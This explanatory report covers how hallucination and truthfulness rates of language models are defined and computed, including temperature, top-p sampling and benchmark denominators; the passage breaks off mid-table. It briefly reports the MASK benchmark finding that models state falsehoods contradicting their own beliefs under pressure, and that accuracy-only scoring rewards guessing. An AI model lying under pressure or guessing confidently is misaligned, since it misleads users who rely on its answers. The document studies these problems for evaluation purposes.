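# How model version, sampling temperature and task type affect the truthfulness of language model outputs

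## What truthfulness means and which three conditions are varied

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look up facts, summarise documents and hold conversations. Some of what the models write is false. The amount of false text depends on the model version, the task and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Researchers study these effects by giving models a set of questions or documents, changing one of the conditions and counting the errors.

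### How a model produces a statement

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. Software that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will answer "Sydney" about one time in five, while software that always picks the most probable token will never do so. But another version of the model might give "Sydney" the highest probability, and then always picking the most probable token would produce the false answer every time. No step in this process checks whether the text is true. The probabilities come from training on large amounts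 of text, and they favor true answers only to the extent that the training made them do so.

### Truthfulness, honesty and faithfulness

Truthfulness is a relation between what a model states and how the world is. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate it from honesty, which is a relation between what a system states and what it believes, and they write the definitions as implications:

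- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with a mistaken belief is not, because it will state that belief. Evans and colleagues also note that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements trivially satisfies all three definitions, so a test of truthfulness has to record how often the model answers.

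Honesty is harder to test because the tester needs some way to know what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It then tests the model on the same matter in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as drafting a press statement. The benchmark records a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one, and an inaccuracy if the neutral answer is wrong. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

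*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, but that honesty has no working definition when they can't. Most tests of truthfulness avoid this problem by counting false statements without determining whether the model assessed them to be false.

Faithfulness is agreement between an output and a supplied text, so a faithful summary contains only what the document supports. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an output that is truthful but not faithful. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. An output can also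 be faithful but false, as when a summary repeats a wrong date from a news article.

### What counts as a hallucination

Broadly, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Individual studies use narrower definitions, which differ from one another.

In computer vision, "hallucination" had a more positive sense and described techniques that fill in missing parts of an image. Liu and colleagues trace its use in language research to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave what became the standard early definition, generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and divided hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article reports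 that regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither supported nor contradicted by the source, as when a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article never mentions China. Under this definition, the addition is a hallucination even though it may well be true.

That definition requires a source, which a chatbot lacks when it answers a question from memory. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, uses a broader definition that covers any output that looks credible but is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the supplied context. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the idea of a source but treats the training data as that source. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one as output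 inconsistent with the user's input. Under this scheme, a false answer that agrees with the training data is a factual error rather than a hallucination.

The two definitions differ greatly in practice. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, presumably because people had written it so often. This is a hallucination under the *HAD* definition but not under the *HalluLens* one, so Bang and colleagues reclassify TruthfulQA, a widely used test built around popular misconceptions, as a test of factuality. Their definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. They use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

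Studies also disagree about how to treat abstention, in which a model declines to answer or replies that it does not know. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, the 13 models in *HalluLens* declined between 1% (Mistral Nemo) and 83% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the time. Counting refusals as errors ranks those two models in the opposite order from leaving refusals out. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported that their own work had done so.

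Kim and colleagues reserve the word for confident errors, which they divide into two kinds by putting the same question to the model again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt produces the right answer, the original error was a "semantic illusion", meaning that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it. If every attempt fails and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". The labels depend on how many variations the tester tries, since one more attempt could always turn a confabulation into an illusion. Still, the distinction gives a reason to expect that changing the temperature will correct only some errors. By definition, none of the settings tried corrects a confabulation, so removing one probably requires a better-informed model or a supplied document.

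Liu and colleagues try to unify these usages under one definition. They argue that an evaluator always makes three choices, usually without stating them: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source prevails when two conflict. A hallucination is then any output with at least one claim that is false by those choices. A claim that the reference can neither confirm nor refute is labeled "unknown" and does not count, which may exclude some of the additions that Ji and colleagues would call extrinsic hallucinations. The unified definition can therefore give a different count from Ji and colleagues' definition, which it is meant to cover. A report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means little unless the reader knows which definition the testers used.

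### Model version

A model version is a particular set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to compute its probabilities. Providers sell access to versions by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version, while others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version at any time.

Snapshots and aliases are easy to confuse. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a snapshot and "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent snapshot of that model. But "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format as the alias, is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its names with that generation. Google offers aliases for its Gemini models that move automatically to the latest stable release. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company introduced the alias "chat-latest"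 in May 2026 and moved it to a new snapshot in June, August and October, so tests of "chat-latest" in July and September would have used different models.

Some of a model's behaviour can change even when a snapshot fixes its weights. Anthropic warns that updates to the surrounding software, including its safety classifiers and sampling logic, occasionally produce minor differences. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled image input. It had released the models three days earlier, and it advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations.

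### Sampling temperature

A low temperature concentrates the random choice of each token on the most probable candidates, and a high one gives improbable tokens a better chance. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Temperature usually works alongside other filters, such as top-P, which Google's developer documentation describes as discarding the least probable tokens before the choice is made. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the top-P cut-off is 0.5, only the first two can be chosen, whatever the temperature.

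Users of several recent models can no longer set the temperature. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without support for custom temperatures. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 that specifies a temperature can return an error. The developer Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that those two models accept the setting but ignore it. With no error message to alert them, researchers who found the same error rate at settings of zero and one might not realize that their result showed nothing about the effect of temperature.

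### Task type

Tasks differ in what information the model can use, and so in what a checker compares the output with. The first three errors below come from Liu and colleagues, and the last comes from Ji and colleagues.

| Task | What the model has | What the checker uses | An error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book question answering | Only what it retained from training | Facts about the world | Naming Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse |
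| Grounded question answering | A question and supplied documents | The documents | Naming a capital for Freedonia, which the document describes as a fictional country without one |
| Summarisation | A document to shorten | The document | Reporting that a company beat forecasts when the article reports that it missed them |
| Conversation | The earlier turns, sometimes with background text | The earlier turns, the background text or the world | Professing to like the tennis player "Roger Nadal" |

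Grounded question answering and summarisation are grounded tasks, meaning the output must be based on the supplied text. They therefore primarily test faithfulness, while closed-book questions test truthfulness. When the documents do not contain the answer to a grounded question, the model should abstain, and a specific answer counts as a fabrication.

Conversation fits the scheme least well, because much of what people want from it is not factual. Ji and colleagues observed that researchers tolerated very little hallucination in summaries but more in open-ended dialogue, where they also wanted the system to be engaging. An unsupported remark that counts as a failure in a study of summaries can therefore be acceptable in a study of dialogue.

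### Why anyone compares the rates

The most common reason to compare models is to choose one, and their results can differ widely. When Bang and colleagues asked about animals, products and other things that do not exist, Llama 3.1 405B answered as if these things were real 7% of the time, and Mistral 7B did so 86% of the time. Those models date from 2024, and published figures soon go out of date. Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in the seven weeks to 9 November 2026, and scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, then fourteen months old, for retirement from its own service at the end of that month. Once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders who relied on that service can no longer repeat tests of the model.

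DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends a temperature of 0.0 for coding and mathematics, 1.0 for data analysis, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for creative writing. A developer who follows this advice changes the temperature along with the task, so a difference in error rates between a chat assistant and a data-analysis tool could come from the temperature or the task.

Other people compare versions to judge whether models are becoming more truthful over the years. Results on TruthfulQA show why one comparison is not enough. Larger early models scored worse than smaller ones because they had learned more popular misconceptions, but later, still larger models reversed the trend. Ren and colleagues object to reading such gains as growing honesty, since more knowledge alone can raise a model's score.

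## How a rate of false information is calculated

Suppose a tester asks a model N closed-book questions and sorts the replies into C correct answers, I incorrect answers and A abstentions, so that N = C + I + A. Testers divide I by different totals and call each result a "hallucination rate".

### Three denominators

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides the number of false answers by the total number of questions, N. Bang and colleagues exclude abstentions and divide by the number of correct and false answers, C + I. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, excludes correct answers and divides by the number of remaining replies, which is I + A if every reply is correct, false or an abstention.

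The choice matters a good deal. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. Those figures are enough to work out all three rates:

| Rate | What it measures | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
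| I/N | How often a question gets a false answer | 26% | 75% |
| I/(C+I) | How often an answer is false, given that the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| I/(I+A) | How often the model answered wrongly, given that it did not answer correctly | 33% | 99% |

The older model is worse by every rate, but the gap between the two models is 49 percentage points in the first row, 22 in the second and 65 in the third.

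Someone deciding whether to offer customers a chatbot might want I/N, the chance that a question will produce a false answer. A customer who already has an answer needs I/(C+I), because questions the model declined are no longer relevant. I/(I+A) is mostly useful to developers who want a model to detect when it can't answer correctly, for example so that it runs a search instead of guessing.

I/(I+A) only roughly measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, though people often describe it that way. Some wrong answers are what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions rather than the result of gaps in knowledge, and the calculation excludes guesses that turn out to be correct.

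### How two models can swap places

Changing the denominator can reverse a ranking of models if they abstain at different rates. The models in this table are invented, and each was asked 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | I/N | I/(C+I) | I/(I+A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 50% | 25% |
| Bold | 70 | 25 | 5 | 25% | 26% | 83% |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

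Cautious has the lower rate by I/N and by I/(I+A), while Bold has the lower rate by I/(C+I). Silent is useless because it declines every question, yet its rate is zero by the first two formulas, lower than that of Cautious or Bold. Its rate by I/(C+I) is undefined because it gives no answers.

The choice of formula can change how two models compare. In the Wikipedia test by Bang and colleagues, 48% of the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave were wrong, against 45% for GPT-4o, so the two look about equally reliable by this measure. But Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o only 4%. As a share of all replies, including refusals, 8% of Llama's were false and 43% of GPT-4o's. I/(I+A), which divides incorrect answers by the sum of incorrect answers and abstentions, gives 9% for Llama and 91% for GPT-4o. Llama also answered only 9% of the questions correctly, against 53% for GPT-4o.

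Whether those abstentions deserve credit depends on the question. Bang and colleagues call them "false refusals" because the models should have known the answers, but in their test about things that do not exist, declining is the right response.

### AA-Omniscience, worked through

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of Artificial Analysis's test. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. The tested model has no documents or search tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

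Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

With P for the number of partially correct answers, Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

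I / (P + I + A).

The denominator contains every reply except the correct ones. Anyone who knows a model's accuracy can therefore convert the hallucination rate into a share of all replies:

I/N = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, the highest it had recorded until then, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Fable 5.1 failed to answer 32.8% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 72.6% of those, so 23.8% of all its replies were false. The same calculation gives 22.0% for Fable 5.

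| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, C/N | 65.4% | 67.2% | 1.8 pp |
| Hallucination rate, I/(P+I+A) | 63.6% | 72.6% | 9.0 pp |
| False share of all replies, I/N | 22.0% | 23.8% | 1.8 pp |
| False share of right and wrong answers, I/(C+I) | 25.2% | 26.2% | 1.0 pp |

A gap of 9 points in the published rate becomes a gap of less than 2 points in the share of replies that are false. Over 1,000 questions of this kind, Fable 5.1 would give about 18 more false answers than Fable 5 and about 18 more correct ones, because it abstained or gave a partial answer less often. (Strictly, these are the results of a service as well as a model. Anthropic's software passed requests that its safety filters had flagged to other Claude models, which wrote about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests.)

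Converting a hallucination rate to a share of all replies sometimes confirms the reported improvement. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and an accuracy 4 points higher. The formula implies that the false share of all replies fell by at least 45%, whatever the two accuracies were. However, these results are for hard questions and one way of counting. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and the company lowered that figure to 2% the same day, as Fortune (2026) reported.

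In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. It warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new ranking with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of incorrect ones. About 12% of its replies were therefore false. That is 13% of its right and wrong answers combined, and about 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Because the published figures are rounded, the last number could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

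Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol on the same version. These rates are percentages of the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that the model is wrong more than half the time. It would mean that 15% of all replies were false if the model's accuracy were 75%, and 24% if it were 60%.

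Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates in the ranking, at 4% each. Since I/N cannot exceed the hallucination rate, at most about 4% of their replies were false, clearly fewer than for Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. With only 1.7 billion weights, it can store comparatively little knowledge, so its low rate is probably the result of declining most of the questions.

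One advantage of this denominator is that removing questions every model answers correctly does not change the hallucination rate, because C shrinks while P, I and A stay the same. The other two rates rise. For example, removing 50 such questions from the invented Bold model's test would raise its I/N from 25% to 50%.

The drawback of the hallucination rate is that it can rise between two versions because the newer one knows the answers to questions the older one declined. For example, the older version might answer 50 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly, and decline 25. The newer version answers those last 25 correctly and makes the same 25 errors. False answers make up 25% of all replies for both versions, but the hallucination rate doubles from 50% (25 of the 50 replies that were not correct) to 100% (25 of 25).

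### Subtracting wrong answers from right ones

A single score can combine knowledge and error. The one that Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, and that version 1.1 calls the net score, is

100 × (C − I) / N.

The index runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. Abstentions and partial answers count as zero. The index comes to 43.4 for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis reported the two as tied.

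The formula fixes the cost of an error: one wrong answer cancels one right answer. A more general score is C − kI, where k is the penalty for each error. If a model has probability p of being right, answering adds p − k(1 − p) to its expected score and abstaining adds nothing, so answering pays only when

p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, as in the index, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With k = 0, the score is plain accuracy and guessing never lowers it, which is why OpenAI argues that accuracy-based tests push developers towards models that guess. Its example is a model that does not know someone's birthday and names a date at random. The guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so its expected score is slightly above zero under plain accuracy and about −0.995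 under the index.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 tie only because k, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would lead, at −0.6 against −4.2 for Fable 5.1, and with no penalty Fable 5.1 would lead. The SimpleQA comparison depends much less on the choice of k. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 2 more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini but also 49 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only if k is below about 1/25, which is lower than almost anyone who relies on the answers would accept.

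No single value of k suits every use. The index counts a wrong drug dose, which could kill someone, the same as a wrong date in a pub quiz. It also applies no penalty for abstaining, although a person who gets no answer has to look elsewhere.

The Silent model, which declines every question, scores zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, only three of which scored above zero. They consider the case rare in practice, since even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so a model that declined every question would get 5 of the 15 points available for these two measures.

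### Claims, responses and conversations

Errors are easy to count in replies to short questions because each reply contains one answer. A biography or a legal memo may contain dozens of claims, most of them true. For these longer texts, a tester can report the share of claims that are false, or the share of responses or conversations that contain at least one false claim.

The share of claims that are false, the average number of false claims per response, and the chance that a response contains at least one false claim differ more as responses get longer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, a response with n claims contains 0.02 × n false ones on average. If the errors are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

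| Claims in the response | Average number of false claims | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% |

So a model that starts writing longer answers will state more falsehoods even if each claim is as reliable as before. The last row applies both to one long report and to a conversation of ten replies with five claims each. In that conversation, 2% of the claims would be false, 10% of the replies would contain a false claim, and the conversation as a whole would have a 64% chance of containing one.

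It is a strong assumption that errors are independent. A model that has confused two people with the same name may get a whole paragraph wrong, and an early mistake in a conversation can lead to later ones. Converting between a claim-level rate and a response-level rate therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster. If each response contains 50 claims, a claim-level rate of 2% could mean that 2% of responses are entirely false and the rest contain no errors, or that every response contains exactly one false claim, which makes the response-level rate 100%.

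To count claims, a tester first has to find them. The best-known method is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 and applied to biographies written by language models. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. A person or a program checks each statement against a reference, in this case Wikipedia.
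3. The score for the response is the share of its statements that the reference supports, and the score for the model is the average over its responses.

The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four statements: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and both were in physics. The last is false because her second prize was in chemistry, so the sentence scores 75% for accuracy. A tester who counted whole sentences would mark it wrong.

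The score depends on how finely the first step divides the text into statements. If the program also listed "Curie was born" and "Curie won a prize", the same sentence would score five out of six, or 83%, although its content is unchanged. A statement can also count as unsupported because Wikipedia does not mention it, so one minus the score is the share of unsupported claims, some of which may be true.

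The rate also depends on how responses are combined. Suppose one response has 2 claims and another has 18, and each response contains one false claim. Pooling all the claims gives a rate of 2 in 20, or 10%. Averaging the two responses' rates, as FActScore does, gives 28%, because the short response counts as much as the long one.

FActScore leaves out responses in which a model declines to answer, so it is the claim-level counterpart of I/(C+I) and has the same weakness, that a model can score well by writing very little. A biography consisting of one true statement gets 100%. Bang and colleagues therefore report both precision and recall in their test of long answers. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. Claude 3 Haiku had a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%, while Llama 3.3 70B had 52% and 75%, so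 Haiku's claims were more reliable but Llama supplied more true information. On a measure that combines precision and recall, they scored 59% and 60%.

Counting whole responses makes more sense than counting individual claims when one error can spoil the result. Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which AI agents draft legal documents, checks each document against the source files. According to Artificial Analysis, a document with any "material" hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This standard separates serious errors from minor ones, whereas claim-level methods give a misspelled street name the same weight as an invented court ruling. If every false claim were material, a memo with fifty independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, would fail nearly two times in three.

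## How temperature changes which answer a model gives

Temperature affects the error rate by changing how often a model gives each of its possible answers. The software applies the temperature after the model finishes its calculations, just before picking a token, so the model's weights and its ranking of candidate tokens stay the same at every setting.

### The formula

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, the logit. The software then turns the logits into probabilities:

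p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, exp is the exponential function, and p_i is the probability that the software picks token i. The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

At T = 1 the formula leaves the logits unchanged and gives the probabilities the model learned in training. A T below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which shifts probability towards the most likely token. A T above 1 narrows the gaps, and at very high values all tokens become almost equally likely. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software uses greedy decoding instead.

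The same calculation can be done with probabilities instead of logits. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so for three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each square by their total, 0.46, gives new probabilities of 78%, 20% and 2%.

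### Two worked cases

Suppose a model at T = 1 has three possible one-token answers to each of two questions. For the capital of Canada, it gives Ottawa a probability of 0.6, Toronto 0.3 and Montreal 0.1. For the capital of Turkey, it gives Istanbul 0.6, Ankara 0.3 and Izmir 0.1. The correct answer is the most probable one for Canada but the second most probable for Turkey.

| How often the model gives the true answer | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
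|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (Ottawa) | 100% | 78% | 60% | 52% |
| Turkey (Ankara) | 0% | 20% | 30% | 33% |

A low temperature makes the model more likely to answer correctly about Canada, but also more likely to give the wrong answer about Turkey. A higher temperature makes Ankara, the correct answer, more likely, but its probability never rises above about 34%. Istanbul remains more likely at every temperature because the formula preserves the order of the tokens.

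The effect on a whole test therefore depends on the mix of questions. This table gives the expected number of correct answers out of 100 for three mixes:

| Questions like Canada | Questions like Turkey | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 61 | 51 | 46 |
| 43 | 57 | 43 | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 37 | 39 | 38 |

When the temperature rises from T = 0 to T = 1 on the 43/57 mix, accuracy falls by 40 percentage points on questions like the Canada one and rises by 30 on those like the Turkey one. The overall score stays the same, so a tester who looked only at that score might conclude that temperature makes no difference. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found something similar when they gave GPT-3.5 questions from two admissions tests, one in analytical reasoning and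 one in mathematics. Average accuracy over all problems stayed about the same, but accuracy on individual problems differed significantly between temperatures, because at T = 0 the model got each problem either always right or always wrong.

Temperature has less effect on which answer a model gives when one answer is much more likely than the rest. If a model gives one answer 99% of the time and a single alternative 1% of the time at T = 1, it still gives the first answer 96% of the time at T = 1.5. Most of its outputs therefore remain true if that answer is true.

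### Why temperature adds no knowledge

Temperature doesn't change a model's weights or the text it is given, which together determine what it can state. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), who work for a maker of heating and cooling equipment, point out in *Toward Epistemic Stability* that in industrial uses a low temperature makes replies more repeatable but cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model. They therefore did not count lowering the temperature among their methods for reducing hallucinations.

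Models repeat some wrong answers even when sampling adds a good deal of randomness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly with greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each at T = 0.5. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. In two families of open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

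A unanimous result at T = 0.5 is weaker evidence of a fixed belief than it looks, because that setting already makes other answers less likely. With two possible answers, one that has a probability of 82% at T = 1 has a probability of 95% at T = 0.5, and would appear in all 15 samples about half the time. Some of these errors might therefore no longer be unanimous at a higher temperature.

For some questions, a model gives no correct answer even when it is sampled many times. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model at T = 1. On average across the models, all 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions.

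Gekhman and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So random sampling does not reliably produce the correct answer even when the model has stored it. Using the classifier to choose among the sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% relative to greedy decoding, but a user who gets one random answer does not benefit from this selection.

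Turkey is one of many cases in which the correct answer ranks just below the model's choice. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that when a model replies that it is unsure, the next-ranked tokens often contain the correct answer. At a higher temperature, the model would sometimes pick the correct token, but it would also pick the wrong ones around it more often.

### Answers longer than one token

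When an answer takes several tokens, greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose a model is naming the author of a novel and gives "Anna Kurz" a probability of 40%, "Maria Lang" 30% and "Maria Weiss" 30%. "Maria" is the more probable first name, at 60%, so greedy decoding starts with it and cannot produce "Anna Kurz". Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of "Anna Kurz" from 40% to 31%. A low temperature favours the most probable next token, which can lead to a less probable text. Karan and Du describe the belief that it favours the most probable whole text as a common misconception.

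Temperature also changes the risk that a long text contains an error. For example, a biography might have 20 places where one token decides whether a statement is true. If the model assigns a probability of 95% to the right token and 5% to a single wrong one at each place, and the choices are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 100% at T = 0, 95% at T = 0.5, 36% at T = 1 and 7% at T = 1.5. But if the wrong token is more likely at even one of the 20 places, greedy decoding (T = 0) will always produce a biography with an error.

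Each token choice affects later ones, because the chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this by changing one word in the opening of a sentence and letting ChatGPT finish it. Given an opening in which Roman numerals place a "smaller" value first, the model correctly explained how they show subtraction. When the opening had "larger" instead, the model put the smaller value second and still called it subtraction, although writing "after" instead of "before" would have made the sentence true. A single unlucky token can therefore make the rest of a sentence false, even where the model would otherwise have chosen correctly.

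Greedy decoding avoids improbable tokens picked by chance, but it can get stuck repeating itself. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, often fell into loops when the software searched for the most probable text. Each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more probable. Random sampling breaks such loops, but Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found in *From Loops to Oops* that it replaced some of the repetition with invented facts, which are harder for a reader to notice.

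### Top-p sampling

The examples with three answers understate the effect of a high temperature, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 90% and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 10% equally. At T = 1.5, each unsuitable token is still very improbable, but their combined probability is 83%, and the right token's is 17%. This helps explain why GPT-3.5's text became incoherent as the temperature approached 1.6 in Renze and Guven's tests.

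Holtzman and colleagues called this mass of improbable tokens the "unreliable tail" and proposed cutting it off. Their method, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them to pick a token at random.

With p = 0.85, top-p sampling on the Canada question keeps Ottawa and Toronto, whose probabilities become 67% and 33%, and drops Montreal. With p = 0.5, it keeps only Ottawa, so the result is the same as greedy decoding. It may keep one token where the next word is obvious and hundreds at the start of a story.

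The two settings interact. If the software applies the temperature first, then at T = 1.5 Ottawa and Toronto together have just over 84% of the probability. That is below the 0.85 threshold, so the model can sample Montreal again.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that cutting off tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is one that could occur in real text. This does not guarantee that the text is true. The wrong answer "Istanbul" could easily occur after "The capital of Turkey is", and top-p will never remove it while it is the most probable token.

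### Factual-nucleus sampling and its successors

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argued that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. Their example is the false sentence "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister". Nothing in it is false up to the word "is", and many true sentences could begin that way, but after that point few continuations are true. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore lowers the top-p cut-off as each sentence proceeds:

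p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, p is the starting cut-off, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor that keeps some variety. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, 0.35 for the tenth and 0.3 from the twelfth onward. It returns to 0.9 after each full stop.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion weights, which continued sentences taken from a fact-checking dataset. They counted a named entity, such as a person or place, as an error if it did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. These are the results for prompts that were true:

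| Decoding method | Named entities in error | Repetition | Diversity (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% | 0.05 |
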